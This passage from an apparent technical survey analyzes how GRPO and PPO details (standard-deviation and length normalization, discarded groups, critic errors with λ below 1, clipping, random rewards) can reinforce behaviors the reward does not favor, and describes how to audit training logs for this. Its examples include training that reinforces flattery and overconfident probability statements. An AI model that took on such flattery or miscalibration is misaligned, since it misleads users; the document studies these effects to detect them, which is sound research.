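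Dividing by the group's standard deviation can favor some behaviors over others. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive its exact effect when rewards are 0 or 1. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Applied to behavior scores, their result gives the group's applied credit as

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_{\text{correct}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}})$$

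where the bars mark the behavior's rate among correct and wrong responses. Without the division, the first factor would be $\sigma^2$. For the flattery example, where $\sigma$ is 0.5, these formulas give the same applied credits as before, 0.20 and 0.10.

Dividing by $\sigma$ can't reverse a behavior's credit within one of these groups, because $\sigma$ is never negative, but it does change how much each prompt counts. In very large groups, the division multiplies the weight of a given covariance between behavior and reward by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the prompt. This factor is 4.6 at a success rate of 5 percent and 2 at 50 percent, so the harder prompt counts 2.3 times as much.

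Real groups are small, which reduces the difference. With eight responses per group, the expected update reaches 54 percent of its large-group value at a success rate of 5 percent and 93 percent at a success rate of 50 percent, so the ratio falls from 2.3 to about 1.3. The factor of five given earlier for a problem solved once in a hundred attempts falls to about 1.4. Many groups for such a problem contain no correct response, and when a group does contain one, its standard deviation is far above the large-group value.

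A ratio of 1.3 can still reverse the total credit for a behavior. Suppose half the prompts are easier, with a success rate of 50 percent, and half are hard, with a success rate of 5 percent. For each kind, 40 percent of all responses flatter, but among correct responses the share is 37.6 percent on the easier prompts and 60 percent on the hard ones. The table shows the expected applied credit with groups of eight.

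| Advantage | 50 percent success | 5 percent success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out baseline | −0.0120 | +0.0100 | −0.0010 |
| Group mean | −0.0105 | +0.0088 | −0.0009 |
| Group mean, then division by standard deviation | −0.0223 | +0.0247 | +0.0012 |

More flattery would slightly reduce the average reward, but GRPO gives it positive credit because the hard prompts count for more. A reversal like this requires the effects on different prompts to nearly cancel, so it is unlikely for a behavior that the reward consistently favors.

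Bay and Yearick estimated how much the division matters for a realistic mix of problems, using 215,608 math problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10 percent or above 90 percent contribute 24.7 percent of the total update with the division and 13.9 percent without it. In a simulated run with groups of eight, they contributed 17.0 percent with the division and 14.3 percent without it.

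A developer might want the division because it helped with hard problems in the simulation. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of problems was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. A language model may not show the same benefit, because each problem in the simulation had its own single parameter and nothing learned on one could affect another.

### Dividing by length

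GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, so a token in a long response has a smaller weight than one in a short response with the same advantage. The two responses' weights add up to the same total, so an auditor has to compare weights per token to see the difference.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dividing each answer's loss by its length makes wrong answers longer. The division weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. It also strengthens the reward for short correct ones, so the model learns to be brief when it is right. A habit such as repeated self-checking could then survive in failed attempts because it makes them longer.

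Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO, a version without either division, by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems. With both algorithms, responses grew longer as reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after reward gains slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. These results suggest that some of the growth comes from the algorithm, though developers often take longer responses as a sign that a model is learning to reason. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the division by length alone.

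PPO implementations can have the same problem as GRPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but all five open-source implementations examined by Liu and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it makes no difference because every sequence has the same length.

### Discarding groups with equal rewards

When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen for 44 percent of the math problems above with groups of eight. Some systems, including the GRPO variant DAPO, discard these groups to save computation. DAPO samples more prompts to replace them.

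Discarding changes the average of what remains. For groups of four and a success rate of 0.1, the average baseline in the remaining groups is

$$\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}=\frac{0.0999}{0.3438}=0.29$$

or almost three times the true success rate. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove the general result for rewards of 0 or 1. Among groups with mixed rewards, advantages are too low on average when the success rate is below one half, and too high when it is above one half. The paper is explicit that this holds only among the mixed groups. Over all groups, including the uniform ones, the group mean equals the true success rate on average.

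Yang and colleagues also show that correct responses to hard prompts have smaller advantages than they should, and warn that a model may learn too little from these prompts. In the example, a correct response in a mixed group has an average advantage of 0.676 instead of 0.9. But nearly all of this gap comes from including the response in its own baseline, which alone would reduce 0.9 to 0.675. That reduction applies equally to every prompt. Discarding mostly affects wrong responses, whose average advantage is −0.277 in the mixed groups instead of −0.1, because it removes the many wrong responses with an advantage of zero.

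A group whose responses all get the same reward adds nothing to GRPO's update, so discarding it can't change which responses to that prompt the expected update favors. Yang and colleagues propose reweighting advantages by estimated prompt difficulty, which improved results on five math benchmarks. The improvement may come from giving hard prompts more weight, which can help whether or not the original advantage estimate was biased.

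The way a system replaces the discarded groups affects how much each prompt counts. If it draws other prompts, the balance between prompts stays about the same. If it keeps resampling the same prompt until the rewards differ, then with groups of four, a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 counts 2.9 times as much as it would without resampling, compared with 1.14 times for a prompt at 0.5. Behaviors that correlate with success on hard prompts then get more credit.

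Discarding groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong also distorts how often behaviors appear in the log. Suppose 10 percent of responses are correct, and 60 percent of correct responses and 20 percent of wrong ones contain flattery. Flattery then appears in 24 percent of the model's responses, but in 32 percent of the responses in a log of only the mixed groups.

### A case where normalization reinforced overconfidence

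When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation can't reverse a behavior's credit within a group, but it can reverse the expected credit for a single prompt when the outcome is random and one outcome determines the whole group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found this in models trained to predict probabilities.

They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual experimental result. On average, this reward is highest when the stated probability is the true one. They also ran a simulation with 20 categories of question whose true probabilities they knew. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often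 the event occurred.

| Algorithm | Simulation | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division by standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

In the simulation, GRPO learned to state the lowest available probability when the true probability was below one half, and the highest when it was above. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

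Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and the model gives two answers, 0.8 and 0.95. If the event happens, the overconfident answer gets 0.17 more reward than the other. If it doesn't, the overconfident answer gets 1.39 less. The average difference is 0.8 × 0.17 − 0.2 × 1.39 = −0.14, so the reward favors the honest answer. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into the same pair of advantages, +1 for the higher-scoring answer and −1 for the other. The overconfident answer then has an average advantage of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6, because it scores higher more often and the size of the gap no longer matters.

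The two versions of GRPO differed only in whether they included the division, so this is strong evidence that the division caused the overconfidence. The same could happen in any run where every response in a group depends on the same random outcome, such as a forecast of one event or a bet on one market movement. It is less of a concern when a program checks the answers to math problems, because those outcomes aren't random.

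### Checking a run for these effects

An auditor can look for all of these effects by recalculating applied credit with a simpler advantage. This requires the rewards, the behavior scores, the applied weights, and at least two responses to each prompt:

1. Replace each response's weight with its reward minus the average reward of the other responses in its group.
2. Multiply these weights by the behavior scores and average within each group. The result is the ordinary sample covariance between the behavior and the reward.
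3. Average over all the groups the model generated, counting any discarded uniform group as zero.
4. Calculate the covariance within each group again with the weights that the code applied, average in the same way, and compare.

The two sets of numbers will differ in overall size, so comparing behaviors with each other is more informative, for example by dividing each behavior's credit by the credit for correctness. If flattery has a much larger relative credit under the applied weights, or a different sign, something in the code reinforced it beyond the effect of the reward. Adding the group mean, the standard deviation and the length division back one at a time will show which one caused this. Any remaining difference must come from another step, such as a critic or clipping.

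Small differences take a lot of data to detect. In the example with hard and easier prompts, the leave-one-out credit was −0.001, while its standard error from one batch of 4,096 responses would be about 0.003. An auditor would need around a hundred batches to be confident of the sign, and the credit may change over that many batches.

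## How errors in a learned critic become reinforcement

A critic gives each token its own baseline, but errors in the critic's predictions can bias the advantage. If the critic overrates a phrase, training can reinforce that phrase even though it adds nothing to the score. Whether this happens depends mainly on λ (lambda), a setting in the formula PPO typically uses to calculate advantages.

### Generalized advantage estimation

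Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed the formula while training simulated robots to walk. Let $\hat V(s_t)$ be the critic's prediction of future reward from state $s_t$, which for a language model is the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$. The formula starts from the change in this prediction when the model writes one token:

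$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

When a program checks the final answer, the reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token, and the predicted value after the last token is zero. The advantage adds up the current change and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ at each step:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

As is usual for language models, this version has no discounting, so a late reward counts as much as an early one. If λ is 0, the advantage is the immediate change in the critic's prediction. If λ is 1, the predictions for later states cancel, leaving the reward minus $\hat V(s_t)$. Values in between reduce noise by giving less weight to what happens later in the response.

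In generalized advantage estimation, setting λ below 1 reduces the direct weight of the final reward on earlier tokens. With the common setting of 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6 percent of the final reward directly. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the critic's predictions therefore determine nearly all of the advantage for most tokens.

### From a wrong prediction to unearned credit

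Suppose the critic is right everywhere except that it overvalues the state after a certain token by $e$. That prediction appears twice in the token's advantage. It is added in $\delta_t$ and subtracted in $\delta_{t+1}$, which has a weight of λ, so the token receives unearned credit of

$$e-\lambda e=e(1-\lambda)$$

The same error enters the next token's advantage as $-e$. The critic made that prediction before the model chose the next token, so the error is the same for every possible choice. It therefore acts as a baseline, and its effect averages out. The previous token's credit of $e(1-\lambda)$ doesn't average out, because a different token would have led to a state without the error.

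At λ = 1, a bad critic therefore only adds noise, while at lower values training also rewards whatever the critic overrates. Schulman and colleagues prove this in general and interpret the critic as, in effect, adding to the model's reward when its prediction rises and subtracting from it when the prediction falls. An overrated phrase gets a bonus of $e$ when it appears, and the same amount is subtracted later. A λ below 1 shrinks that later subtraction, so the phrase keeps some of its bonus.

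The table applies this to a critic that overvalues a response by 0.1 after the phrase "let me check", which is treated as one token. The phrase has no effect on whether the answer is correct, so it should receive no credit.

| λ | Unearned credit if the error lasts one token | Unearned credit if it lasts 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses $e(1-\lambda^m)$ for an error that persists for $m$ tokens. This case is probably more realistic, since a critic that overvalues careful-sounding text is unlikely to stop doing so one token later. A λ of 0.95 then gives little protection, and the effect on the phrase is about the same as if the scorer had added a bonus of 0.092 for it.

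An auditor can miss this effect by adding up the weights of all the tokens in a response. Tokens before the phrase also receive some unearned credit. For a phrase well into the response, the credit on the phrase and those earlier tokens adds up to almost exactly $e$ at λ = 0.95. The next token's $-e$ cancels it, so the error has almost no effect on the sum even though the phrase is being reinforced. In a PPO run, the auditor should therefore look at the weights on the behavior's own tokens.

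Setting λ to 1 protects against critic errors only if the critic's prediction doesn't depend on the token it is used to judge. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, give critics information that the policy lacks, such as the solved grid in a Sudoku puzzle. Adding this information is safe, but adding later tokens from the same response or that response's reward could bias the update. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, replace the critic with a small predictor that takes the policy's internal activity over a whole response as input. To avoid the bias, they sample two responses to each prompt and use each one to predict the baseline for the other.

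### A critic that made responses shorter

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) report a case in which a critic's errors appear to have changed a model's behavior. When they trained a model on competition math using PPO with common settings, its responses quickly became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward came from a rule-based check of the final answer, which did not obviously favor short responses.

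Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to the critic, which they had initialized from a reward model, as is common. Reward models learn to score complete responses and tend to give unfinished ones lower scores. The critic therefore undervalued the early parts of a response, and its predictions rose as the response went on. They found that earlier tokens had more inflated advantages, and concluded that this pushed the model toward short responses.

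The derivation above suggests a slightly different explanation. Inflation in the critic's scores averages out when it affects every possible token at a given position. But this critic scores text that looks more complete higher than text that begins another round of reasoning, so when λ is below 1, the model gets credit for tokens that start to conclude the answer.

Yuan and colleagues fixed the collapse by training the critic on responses from a fixed policy before the run began, and by using λ = 1 for the critic's training targets while allowing a lower λ for the policy's advantages. Together, these changes raised PPO's score on AIME, a high-school math competition, from 5.6 to 49.0.

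When λ is below 1, their formula includes the critic's predictions for later states, and errors in those predictions bias the policy's update. Training the critic better reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Their argument that an arbitrary critic adds no bias holds for the prediction for the current state, which is only a baseline, but not for the predictions for later states.

Developers still disagree about the right value of λ. *VAPO* (2025) recommends a λ below 1 for the policy because it speeds up training. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against this for language models because of the bias, and use λ = 1 in their experiments. An auditor should check λ first, because the rest of the investigation may be unnecessary if λ = 1.

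### How well critics judge partial responses

VinePPO (2024) estimates the value of a partial response without a critic, by having the model continue the response several times and averaging the rewards. Its developers had found that critics often failed to distinguish promising steps from unproductive ones. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out that generating these continuations during training takes a lot of computation, and ask whether critics can be made accurate instead.

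Shan and colleagues first tested ordinary critics, which output a number directly after reading the text. They kept the policy fixed and trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, using ten random seeds for each size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between seeds. They suspect that predicting success can require more steps of computation than a network performs in one pass.

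Their alternative is a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. On problems like those in its training data, its mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for an ordinary critic. The ordinary critic's predicted chance of success is therefore typically off by about 0.26, so an error of 0.1 after a particular phrase is plausible.

Shan and colleagues also tested whether critics could pick the best of several candidate segments, which is closer to what the policy update needs. They determined the best candidate by averaging the rewards of repeated continuations from each one.

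| Number of candidates | Random choice | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Models trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9 percent on six math benchmarks, compared with 50.4 percent for PPO with a pretrained ordinary critic and 50.2 percent for GRPO. Each training iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO, so the gain is modest for the extra computation. When choosing among eight candidates, the generative critic still picked a wrong one two-thirds of the time.

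In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether critics' predictions change correctly as a response gets better or worse. At each of five checkpoints, Qwen3-8B-Base answered 64 prompts eight times each. The researchers cut every response at nine points, from 10 to 90 percent of its length, and had the model continue it 128 times from each point. They then compared the measured change in success rate between neighboring points with the change the critic predicted.

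At the first checkpoint, PPO's critic was right 50.3 percent of the time about whether the chance of success rose or fell. At the last, it was right 45.9 percent of the time. When the model wrongly claimed in one response that an equation had only one solution, the measured chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04. Noise in the measurements could pull the agreement toward 50 percent, but it is unlikely to explain a result below that.

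Wang and colleagues' improved critic adds a small amount to the log-odds of success for each token. This follows from Bayes' rule, under which a token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its probability in successful continuations to its probability in failed ones. If "let me check" is twice as likely in continuations that succeed as in ones that fail, it doubles the odds. The critic raised the average score on seven math benchmarks from 37.5 to 45.9 percent. On a fixed policy, however, it predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.7 percent for an ordinary critic with the same training loss.

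The main experiments used λ = 1, where critic errors add noise to the updates but don't bias them, so the improvement probably came from less noisy updates. The new critic also did better than the old one at λ = 0.95 and λ = 0.

Neither study breaks down critic errors by behavior. A critic can be very inaccurate without favoring any behavior, if its errors are unrelated to what the model does. The errors may also change during a run. A critic that trains on actual rewards should eventually learn that "let me check" is worth less than it predicted, especially once the phrase becomes common. But Wang and colleagues measured declining accuracy, which is a reason not to count on this.

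### When every token shares one weight

GRPO has no critic, so it avoids this bias. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, but each token should still get the correct credit on average over many batches, because only differences between the choices available at the same point affect the expected update.

In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured every token's probability before and after a single GRPO step. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their response's advantage. The share of tokens that became more likely was very similar in correct and wrong responses. This pattern largely disappeared when they trained only on correct responses.

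The explanation is that all tokens share the same network, so an update to one also affects others. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in the log-probability of token $j$ is approximately

$$\Delta\log p_j\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_k A_k\,\langle g_j,g_k\rangle$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $A_k$ is the weight of token $k$, and $g_k$ is the gradient of its log-probability. The product $\langle g_j,g_k\rangle$ measures how much an update to token $k$ affects token $j$. Using only the network's last layer as an approximation, Cheng and colleagues show that the effect is strongest between two instances of the same token when the model gave both a low probability. An unlikely "check" in a wrong answer can therefore lower the probability of an unlikely "check" in a correct one.

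According to the cancellation hypothesis, tokens that appear in both correct and wrong responses receive opposing pushes that cancel, while tokens more specific to correct responses keep their reinforcement. Cheng and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed selected tokens from an update and measured the effect on another token. Removing low-probability instances of the same token lowered the other token's probability in about 75 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent when they removed random tokens.
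- Training on only the correct responses in a batch mainly reinforced formatting and template tokens. Using the whole batch shifted the reinforcement toward words involved in reasoning.
- They estimated what individual tokens were worth by generating 256 continuations with the token and 256 from just before it. Tokens that GRPO made more likely were worth more on average than those it made less likely, in both correct and wrong responses.
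- They kept all responses to a prompt in the same mini-batch and balanced the numbers of correct and wrong responses. This raised average math scores for all three models tested, from 37.8 to 45.0 percent for the one that gained most.

The first test is the most direct evidence that tokens affect each other in this way, though it used plain gradient descent rather than the usual training optimizer. The batching results are harder to interpret, because the model that gained most had collapsed in its unmodified run, and more stable updates might have helped for other reasons.

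A token can be more common in correct responses without being useful. In the flattery example, compliments are more common in correct responses, but if they come at the end, they can't affect the answer. Reinforcing correct answers with a compliment makes a compliment more likely after a correct answer, and reinforcing those without one makes it less likely. Both get the same positive weight, so the two effects cancel on average, and compliments become more common only because correct answers do. Someone who simply counted tokens would miss this and conclude that compliments keep some reinforcement.

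This cancellation can fail in a real run. Many training systems split a batch into mini-batches at random and update the model after each one, so a prompt's correct and wrong responses may fall in different updates. When Cheng and colleagues deliberately separated them, performance dropped substantially. An auditor of a GRPO run should therefore record which mini-batch each response was in and check whether each prompt's weights average zero within each mini-batch.

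### Measuring the critic's errors

If a PPO run used λ below 1, an auditor can test whether its critic favored a behavior by continuing partial responses from a saved checkpoint. For "let me check", the steps would be:

1. Find places in the log where the phrase occurs, and cut each response just after it.
2. Have the checkpoint that wrote the response continue it, and score the results with the original scorer. The average reward is the measured value.
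3. Subtract the measured value from the critic's logged value at that point.
4. Return to the point just before the phrase, let the model write something else, and calculate the critic's error there too.
5. Subtract the error without the phrase from the error with it, and average the differences over all the places.

If the result is 0.1, the critic overrates the phrase by 0.1 compared with the alternatives. To convert this into unearned credit, the auditor also has to measure how long the error lasts by repeating the comparison at several points after the phrase. If the phrase is again treated as one token, an error $l$ tokens after its start has a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{l-1}$. The auditor can use the same continuations to measure how much the phrase improves the chance of success, and then compare its earned and unearned credit.

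This requires the policy's weights, a working scorer, and the critic's predictions. If the run saved only the unnormalized advantages, the auditor can recover the predictions for the logged responses by working backward from the last token. Step 4 also requires the critic's weights, because the alternatives aren't in the log. For an agent, the auditor must restore the files and tools to their state at the cut, which may be impossible if the agent was using a live website.

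The values measured from continuations are also noisy. With 128 continuations and a true success rate of 50 percent, the measured value has a standard error of 0.044, almost half the 0.1 error in the example. This noise is a serious problem for judging any single response, but it matters much less for an average over many responses because it is not systematically high or low.

It is therefore better to spread continuations across many responses than to concentrate them on a few. Suppose the critic's errors have a standard deviation of about 0.26 across responses, as Shan and colleagues' figures suggest, and the auditor can run 12,800 continuations. The estimate of the critic's average error has a standard error of 0.026 with 128 continuations for each of 100 responses, and 0.005 with one continuation for each of 12,800 responses.

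The log already contains one continuation of every partial response, which is the rest of what the model wrote. An auditor can therefore estimate the critic's average error after the phrase without generating new text, by subtracting each response's final reward from the critic's prediction and averaging the differences. This works only if the critic made the prediction before training on that reward, the auditor identifies the phrase without looking at what follows it, and the log includes responses that the trainer discarded. If the phrase occurs several times in a response, those occurrences share a reward, so they aren't independent evidence.

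New continuations are still necessary for rare behaviors and for the alternatives in step 4. How many are needed depends on how much the auditor wants to know. Wang and colleagues generated 5.9 million continuations to study two algorithms at five checkpoints, more than the roughly four million rollouts in the training run that Sheng and colleagues archived. An audit of one phrase at one checkpoint could use a few thousand. An auditor could reasonably start with the logged rewards and generate continuations only if the critic's average error after the phrase differs clearly from its error at similar points in other responses to the same prompts.

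## How clipping can raise behaviors that reward does not favor

GRPO has no critic, so critic errors can't reinforce a behavior. Like PPO, though, it uses clipping, which can make a behavior more or less common even when the reward is unrelated to that behavior.

### When clipping stops a token's gradient

Let $\rho_t$ be the current policy's probability of a token divided by its probability under the old policy, usually the one that generated the batch. For each token, PPO maximizes

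$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest limit. The clipped term is constant outside that range, so its gradient is zero. Because of the minimum, it takes effect only when the token has already passed the limit in the direction its advantage favors. A token that has moved the wrong way keeps its gradient. The table shows the result for $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

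| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average push if advantages are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the token | No gradient | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises the token | Lowers the token | None |
| Above 1.2 | No gradient | Lowers the token | Down |

On the first gradient step every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing. Clipping also doesn't limit the advantage. If one response in a group of 16 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that this full amount enters the gradient while the ratio is near 1.

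The limits are proportional to the old probability. A token at 0.02 loses its upward gradient once it reaches 0.024, while a token at 0.6 can rise to 0.72, a gain 30 times as large. A token at 0.85 never reaches its upper limit, which would be 1.02. A token can still pass its limit, because a single step can overshoot it and updates to other tokens can carry the token further.

### The argument that clipping favors common behaviors

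Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, argue that this asymmetry strengthens a model's existing habits even when rewards are random. The argument has five steps:

1. Random rewards give every response an average advantage of zero, so without clipping the expected update is zero.
2. Once earlier steps have moved some ratios past the limits, clipping leaves a net push back toward the old probabilities.
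3. Rare tokens reach their upper limit after a tiny increase, and very common tokens never reach it.
4. Over many updates, probability therefore moves from rare tokens to common ones.
5. If a model's common behaviors tend to produce correct answers, its accuracy rises.

The first three steps follow from the formula, but the fourth needs more support. A token at 0.02 also has a lower limit, at 0.016, where clipping pushes it back up. The two limits are equally far from 0.02 in probability, so the outcome depends on which one rare tokens cross more often. The upper limit is slightly easier to reach, because the token's logit has to rise by only about 0.19 to get there but fall by about 0.23 to get to the lower one.

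*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* tests the fourth step directly. After one ordinary update to Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers copied the model, the optimizer's state and the next mini-batch, and varied only the clipping in the second update. The upper limit alone lowered entropy by 0.0016, and the lower limit alone raised it by 0.0005. This experiment used real rewards. Entropy also fell in longer runs with random rewards and both limits at 0.2, so the models concentrated on fewer tokens.

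This effect depends on the model already giving some tokens much higher probability than others. In a similar model, one token had at least 90 percent of the probability at 78 percent of positions before training. When training instead started from random weights, which make all tokens about equally likely, entropy stayed roughly constant.

### Random rewards on a math model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip. Accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 math problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

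Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. After training on random rewards, the share rose to 95.6 percent, even though the reward effect of writing code was zero by design.

At the start, 60.9 percent of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0 percent of those without. If only the share of answers with code had changed, accuracy would have risen by about 10 points. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, accuracy rose by 15.0 points. Writing code therefore probably explains much, but not all, of the improvement.

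Three experiments tested whether clipping was responsible by preventing it. One removed clipping from the training code, one enlarged the mini-batch to cover the whole batch, and one shrank the batch to a single mini-batch. The last two allow only one update per batch, so every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped. None of the three reliably reproduced the increase in the model's use of code or in its accuracy over 650 steps.

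However, the runs with one update per batch made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change. With clipping removed from the code, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs improved substantially. Shao and colleagues originally called clipping a conjectured explanation, and their 2026 revision presents it as the explanation, but the successful unclipped runs are a reason for caution.

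Most other model families, including Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse with random rewards. This is compatible with the clipping explanation, because making a model's existing habits more frequent helps only if those habits tend to produce correct answers. One OLMo2 model wrote code in 98 percent of its answers, but only 21 percent of those were correct, compared with 40 percent of its answers without code.

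### Memorized test questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the gains to test questions that leaked into pretraining. They gave models only the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6 percent. Llama3.1-8B reproduced the rest in 3.8 percent. On a benchmark released in 2025, neither model reproduced the rest of any question.

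They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

Some of the apparent gain also came from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template substantially reduced the untrained model's accuracy, and that much of the later improvement was the model adapting to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting, which requires no training.

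Memorization can explain why accuracy on MATH-500 was easy to raise, but not why random rewards would push the model toward its memorized answers. Clipping could explain that, so the two explanations are partly compatible.

### Is the clipping bias large enough?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025) presents the strongest challenge to the clipping explanation. It repeated the random-reward experiment several times and found that clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. Runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. The paper also calculated that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping provides no useful learning signal.

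The unclipped runs are good evidence that clipping isn't necessary for improvement. The calculation is less convincing because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the unclipped part pushes in random directions that average to zero, while upper clipping always withholds an increase. Random pushes accumulate with the square root of the number of updates, but a steady push accumulates in proportion to it. A steady push one-seventeenth as large would therefore match the random pushes after about 17² = 289 updates. This doesn't show that clipping caused the gains, since the true ratio could be much larger than 17, but the calculation doesn't rule that out.

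The paper's alternative explanation is that strong models suffer less from random rewards. It defines damage as the total advantage that correct responses would receive under correct rewards minus what they receive under random ones. For $n_c$ correct responses in a group of $G$, the average damage is

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

In a group of 16, this is 4 when 8 responses are correct and 3 when 12 are correct. But the same formula gives the total under correct rewards, so random rewards remove the whole signal on average, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why strong models' accuracy fluctuates less, but it doesn't explain why their accuracy rises.

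The experiments show that the gains aren't confined to Qwen. A Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent accuracy within 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards. Its gradients then exploded and its accuracy fell sharply.

### Evidence from earlier checkpoints

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the starting model matters when the training data are identical. It compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more specialized data. Both trained on the same saved responses with the same random rewards, with 16 runs for each combination. The table gives accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems.

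| Source of responses | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of responses. In the second row, though, nearly all of the mean gain comes from the one run that reached 80 percent, and the other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. So the last row is better evidence that the starting model matters.

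The problems were synthetic, so memorized test questions can't be the whole explanation. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. One of 32 runs ended at 68.5 percent accuracy, up from 20.5. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never exceeded 23 percent. The instruction evidently helped bring out behavior that training could then reinforce by chance.

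The average change under random rewards was erratic, ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 across 12 checkpoints from the later stage of training. This variation makes these gains easier to reconcile with the unstable results that Wu and colleagues found on clean arithmetic.

In *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the question remains open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They note that the original gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data was collected. They recommend testing several model families on recent benchmarks and including runs with random rewards and runs with format-only rewards.

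### Measuring credit after clipping

Whatever caused the gains on MATH-500, an auditor can't conclude that a run left a behavior's frequency unchanged just because the reward effect is zero. Applied credit can reveal pressure from clipping only if the auditor calculates it with the weights that remain after clipping.

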